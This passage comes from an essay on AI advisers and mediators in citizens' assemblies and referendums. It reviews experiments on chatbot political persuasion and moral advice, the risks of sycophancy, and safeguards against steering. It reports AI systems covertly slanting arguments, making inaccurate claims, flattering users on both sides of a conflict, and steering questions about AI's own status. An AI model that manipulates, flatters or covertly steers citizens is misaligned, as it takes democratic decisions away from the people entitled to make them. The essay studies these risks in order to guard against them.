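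The display was also misleading. The researchers needed every participant to lose, so they fixed each result in advance and chose profiles to match. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw the reverse. This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but a slanted selection of real people made participants trust an invented result more. A government could do the same, so anyone who shows the public a selection of voices from an assembly should let outsiders check how they were chosen.

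### More deliberation, or less of it?

Democracies find it hard to combine equality, mass participation and careful discussion, a problem James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to discuss the question carefully first. An assembly gives its members an equal say and time to think, but it has only about a hundred members. Open online forums let many people argue, but organised groups can dominate them.

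Enríquez, Pei and Pentland think AI could ease this conflict, because the expensive part of deliberation is paying people to prompt others to reflect, sort what they say and keep order, and machines can do all three at little extra cost per person. They think AI should help people reason but leave every judgement to them. They also distinguish between a system that *discovers* agreement among things people have already said and one that *generates* a statement for them to agree on, and they worry that the second could replace deliberation. The Habermas Machine is of the second kind, though participants can criticise and rank its statements.

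Speed is another argument for AI. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and the public worked out a fairer system together, but it took 20 years. Lawmakers can't wait that long to regulate AI systems.

The case against starts with the lack of direct exchange between members in systems like the Habermas Machine. Each member writes to the machine, reads what it has written and writes to it again. A supporter of assisted dying never has to tell a disabled opponent why the risk to her is acceptable, and she never finds out whether he struggled to answer. Gutmann and Thompson call for such direct exchanges when they demand that citizens justify laws to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler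 and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the unspoken cues and personal ties that come from meeting.

It is difficult to say how much those ties matter. The minority in the French convention mostly seems to have accepted the result after meeting the majority face to face. That fits the critics' view, but the space the report gave to the minority's arguments may explain it just as well. Against the critics' view, the British groups with a mediator converged, while those who only read one another's opinions didn't. But the groups without a mediator weren't having a conversation either. The most helpful experiment would randomly assign people to a machine or to a good human facilitator in a room, give both groups the same moral question and the same witnesses, and ask those on the losing side afterwards what they think of the result and of the winning side.

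Until somebody does that, AI's role in an assembly should depend on what it would replace. Members give up their weekends to talk to each other, so a system that mediates between them in writing would take away the conversation they came for. They are better off with AI that transcribes, translates and looks things up.

Before a referendum, a government could offer every voter an hour of deliberation with four strangers, the assembly's evidence and a machine mediator. Most voters outside the assembly would otherwise not deliberate at all. Ireland's voters alone would make about 680,000 groups of five, too many for any government to find enough human facilitators. These sessions would come close to Fishkin and Ackerman's Deliberation Day and meet much of Lafont's objection.

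Governments aren't ready to run anything on this scale. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI in deliberation, and the OECD's list of pilots and one-off projects supports that. The people who accepted the offer would also be volunteers, as assembly members are. To learn what all the groups had concluded, officials would need another machine to summarise up to 680,000 statements, and its summary could omit the minority views that each group had taken care to include.

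## Would AI advice leave the decision with the citizens?

Under the plan to decide later, AI helps people answer the questions that its developers left open. The plan works only if people can take this help without handing over the decision. One test is to imagine that an assembly had a different but equally accurate adviser. If the members would then have voted the other way, the choice of adviser decided the question, even though the members cast the votes.

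### How far a chatbot can move people

*Nature* and *Science* published experiments on AI persuasion on the same day in December 2025. In the *Nature* study, by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, people chatted with a model that argued for a candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election, or for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with British adults about 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with skilled human persuaders.

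The table gives the average shift towards the AI's side, on scales from 0 to 100. The results for Lin's experiments come from Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Patricia Waldron, 2026). The Massachusetts results come from Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* and from *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025).

| Experiment | People | Average shift |
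|---|---|---|
| Lin, United States | 2,306 | 3.9 points among Trump voters, 1.5 among Harris voters |
| Lin, Canada and Poland | 3,648 | About 10 points among opponents |
| Lin, Massachusetts ballot measure | About 500 | Nearly 15 points among opponents |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 15.2 points among opponents, 9.4 among everyone |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 4,055 | 12.9 points among everyone |

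The Massachusetts test is the closest to a referendum on a moral question. It was also the smallest, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a larger effect makes sense because few voters' views on psychedelics are tied to a party. Even fewer voters have party-tied views on the legal status of AI systems, so they would probably be even easier to steer on that question.

A ten-point shift on a scale does not necessarily change anyone's vote, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that it seldom did in the American experiment. But on policy questions in the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. Humans persuaded between 24% and 34%, depending on the group of persuaders, even though one group consisted of 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

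Most of the effect wears off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 British experiments had kept 36% to 42% of their initial shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that Americans had kept about a third. The 12.9-point shift in the 2026 experiments had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But assembly members tend to vote at the end of their last weekend, when an adviser's influence would still be fresh.

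In ordinary life, chatbots have few chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Other users had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of quiet argument. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 voters in every 100. The quiet argument would have shifted about one, which is too few to distinguish from none.

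The quiet version mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. A company that secretly slanted its chatbot would probably move few votes in a referendum, though that could still decide a close one. New Zealand's cannabis bill would have won in 2020 if 12 in every 1,000 voters had switched sides.

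An assembly has neither protection. Its members would discuss the ballot question itself with the adviser, so the single open conversation is the better comparison. The same would be true if a government offered every voter an hour with an AI mediator.

### Facts, true and false

Telling an AI adviser to stick to facts may not stop it from steering citizens, because facts seem to be what persuades people. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for a model, including some to tell stories or appeal to the user's own moral values. The most effective was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 27% further than an instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. According to Petrova, when Lin and colleagues stopped their model from using facts, it lost more than half its effect.

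When the models made more claims, a larger share of them were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones.

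In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). So members of an assembly can't be relied on to catch an adviser's mistakes just by talking to it.

True statements can steer people too. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which 1,912 people read accurate summaries of two events in American history, written either by GPT-4o or by Wikipedia's editors. Nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, yet its readers came away with slightly more liberal opinions. The choice of text therefore mattered, though the result doesn't establish which of the two was slanted. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 336 people deciding whether to change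 American defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values made different choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

### Advice on right and wrong

Advice from a chatbot can change people's answers to moral questions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 490 British people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it could sell for $300 online. After reading a chatbot's advice, people changed their answers by an average of 18.5 points out of 100. Everyone got advice, so there was no comparison group, and some of that change may be people answering a little differently the second time. But selfish advice clearly produced more selfish answers.

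Half the participants had first watched the chatbot give useless advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions, but they were as easily persuaded as the rest. In a further experiment, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, though absurd reasons may have put them off. Landes and colleagues think that people defer to advice whenever it seems good enough. Lafont objected to the public deferring to an assembly, and with AI advice the assembly's own members would be deferring to a machine.

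*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found a larger role for explanations. Its 165 participants judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against accepted norms, and an AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. People may not realise how much an AI's advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that 6,896 people across 12 countries trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice. Asking assembly members whether they trust the adviser would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence.

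An adviser can also do harm by agreeing. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines *sycophancy* as output that affirms what users believe whether or not it is correct. *When the market asks no price* reports a benchmark in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases, telling each party that they were right.

In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the model was less likely than other models to mention the other person's perspective. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

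If a supporter and an opponent of legal protection for AI systems each spent an evening with an AI adviser that tended to agree with its users, both might come back more certain of their own views and less curious about the other's. Organisers who looked only for changes of mind would conclude that the adviser had no effect. Developers can reduce this sycophancy by making the model more willing to disagree with users, but they then have to decide what it should disagree with. On a value question they meant to leave to others, that means making the decision themselves.

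### Thirty members and one adviser

An adviser that is more accurate than every member of an assembly can still make the assembly less accurate. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of 99 members has a 60% chance of finding it. If they judge independently, their majority has about a 98% chance of being right, by Condorcet's jury theorem. Now suppose 30 of them copy an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Copying is sensible for each of the 30, because it raises their own chance of being right from 60% to 80%.

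When the adviser is right, the majority is almost certain to be right as well. When the adviser is wrong, it takes 50 correct votes from the other 69 members to outvote the 30 who copied it. On average only about 41 of the 69 will be right, and the chance that 50 are is about 2%. The majority's chance of being right is therefore

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.02 \approx 0.80.$$

When members copy the adviser, the assembly gives the adviser's answer but costs more than asking the adviser directly. With 30 members copying, the adviser would need to be right about 98% of the time for the group to do as well as it did without advice.

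| Arrangement | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All 99 judge independently | 98% |
| 10 copy the adviser | 96% |
| 20 copy the adviser | 86% |
| 30 copy the adviser | 80% |
| 30 copy three advisers, ten each, whose errors are independent | 96% |
| Nobody copies, but advice raises each member's own chance to 65% | More than 99% |

The last row shows the best use of an adviser, which is to improve everyone's own judgement slightly. This helps the group far more than an expert whom a third of the members follow. The result assumes that members' mistakes remain independent, which is optimistic if they all learned from the same source.

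### The circularity problem

Developers would leave value questions to people so that the questions weren't decided by the values of an AI system or a company. If people then ask AI for help, the questions may still be decided by those values, through the order in which the AI presents considerations or the examples it chooses. An assembly could then approve the answer the developer would have built in, and that answer would seem to have public consent.

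Intent alignment doesn't remove the difficulty, because a member who asks for help with a moral question doesn't yet know what they want beyond a good decision. The adviser still has to choose where to begin. If it first compares an AI system to a dog, the conversation will be about suffering, but if it first compares the system to a company, which has legal rights but no feelings, the conversation will be about convenience. Both comparisons are fair, and the adviser can start with either without disobeying the member.

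The problem is most serious when the question concerns AI's own status or power. Strict legal protection for AI systems would cost developers money, while permanently transferring public decisions to AI would give their products lasting authority. If some AI systems do have interests, the adviser also has a stake in the answer. A court lets a party to a case testify openly, but it wouldn't let that party advise each juror in private.

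There is also no neutral way to set up an AI adviser. If a member asks whether it can suffer, answering "yes" invites sympathy, while "no" closes the subject. "Nobody knows" is probably the most accurate answer, but it favours whichever side thinks the law should be cautious. Nobody seems to have measured how much such answers sway people.

Giving everyone the same access to AI wouldn't do much to keep the decision with citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that even if both sides can use the best models, companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. On most issues voters could correct the result later, but not if AI advisers had persuaded them to transfer power to AI permanently.

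Some people wouldn't mind being steered by a good adviser. Matthew Adelstein expects AI that reflects on morality to do better than we do, and on that view an assembly that followed its advice would make a better decision. But Estlund asks would-be moral experts what makes them boss, and the same question applies to AI. A country may decide to defer to AI on moral questions, but it should decide this openly rather than discover years later that its assemblies had already been deferring.

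### People steer each other too

Nobody decides a deep moral question without influence from others. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion, the chair chose the experts, and some members thought the legal warning before a close ballot was one-sided. Voters hear from bishops, newspapers and campaigners, many of whom are selective with the facts. If organisers banned AI advice, members would still face these other influences, and some would just follow the most confident person at their table.

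AI might compare well with that. Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search, according to Luettgau and colleagues (2026), and a chatbot is easier to question than a page of search results. Advice can also make someone more independent. A member who left school at 15 could ask a chatbot to explain a constitutional lawyer's opinion in plain words, as many times as necessary, and then disagree with that opinion. Landes and colleagues distinguish between deferring to an adviser and being convinced by reasons one has weighed, and only deferring takes the decision away from the member.

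This reply works against anyone who wants advice to have no influence at all, but it is weaker as a defence of private AI advisers. Irish members could object to the legal warning because they had all heard it. If each of the 99 had heard a slightly different version in a private conversation, they would have had trouble establishing what the advice was. Human advisers also compete with one another, whereas a handful of companies supply most of the leading AI models, and the same model could advise the assembly, the minister who responds to it and the voters who make the final decision.

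### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

*Advisers from different makers* would protect an assembly best against tampering by one company. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Anyone with a second chatbot open would have seen the difference. Using different makers offers less protection against biases that their models share. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Dolan (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama all favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". If three advisers made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one, and the majority in the example would fall back to 80%.

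A model that tends to answer "no" could give different advice depending on whether the ballot asks if the law should protect AI systems or if owners should be free to treat them as they like. Models have changed a lot since that study, so organisers should test current ones with both wordings before using them.

*Advisers that argue each side* are hard to balance. Lin and colleagues tested models arguing for candidates in three countries, and in all three the models made more inaccurate claims for the right-leaning candidate, so two advisers with identical instructions might not serve their sides equally well. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) describes three biases in debates between models: they lean towards their default view of the topic, agreement with whatever statement they are given, and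 the position of whichever model spoke first.

Organisers can alternate which side opens, have fact-checkers review both sides' claims, and ask human advocates to approve the case each AI adviser makes. With these safeguards, advisers that openly argue for one side still seem preferable to a single neutral adviser, because members can at least see that the advice is meant to persuade them.

*Slowing the adviser down* has better experimental support. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. Those debaters moved people by 9.7 points, so the AI was still persuasive, but it no longer had an advantage over a human witness. An assembly would lose almost nothing by requiring short answers.

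A warning also protects people from AI persuasion, at least in part. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or users can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. This warning reduced how much the AI changed people's opinions by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect.

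The drawback is that people may discount good arguments along with bad ones. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, defending the view that most academic economists hold. People who saw ChatGPT as politically biased were harder to persuade.

*Public logs* make steering easier to detect, though nobody has shown that they make it less effective. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can repeatedly send it the same questions and see whether its answers change. Since members are poor at spotting false claims, professional fact-checkers would have to read the logs. Publishing every conversation would discourage members from admitting doubts or asking basic questions. An assembly could instead publish the adviser's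 instructions and its answers to a standard set of questions, and let a few auditors read members' conversations in confidence.

Recording opinions before and after advice is cheap and worth doing, but it can't separate the adviser's influence from that of the witnesses and the other members. Organisers need a comparison group without AI to do that. An assembly of 99 is too small to provide a good one. If half the tables had the adviser, the difference between the two groups' votes would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and members of the two groups would talk to each other over lunch.

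Testing the adviser on the public first would be better. With 2,000 people, half of them using it, the margin of error falls to about four points. Organisers could also give each half a different adviser, to try the swap imagined at the start as a real experiment. If two equally accurate advisers lead similar people to different verdicts, the assembly should use neither until somebody has worked out why.

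*A period without AI before the vote* would let much of the AI's persuasive effect fade. The follow-ups suggest that a month might remove about 60% of it. But the effects of human persuaders fade at least as completely (from 7.3 points to 0.4 in the 2026 experiments), so a pause weakens good arguments as well as bad ones. The pause would be more useful if members spent part of it writing down, without help, why they hold their view and the best objection to it. Those who can do this have probably been convinced, unlike those who remember only the adviser's recommendation and have deferred to it. Members should also hear the human witnesses and record a first opinion before they use the adviser, so that at least their early judgements are independent of it.

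Organisers have less control in a referendum, because voters use their own chatbots at home. Requests for voting advice are normally rare. In one week of September 2026, they made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Such requests could become more common before a vote like Ireland's in 2024, when many people couldn't tell what the proposals meant. An electoral commission could put the same questions about a proposal to each major chatbot every week of the campaign and publish the answers side by side.

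An assembly should be stricter about using AI when the question concerns AI's own status or power. It could limit AI to clerical work such as translation, and leave explanation and argument to human witnesses. Before allowing anything more, organisers could run the public test with two versions of the adviser, one trained to say that it may have feelings and one trained to deny it. If the two versions produced different majorities, the result would depend on a developer's training decision.
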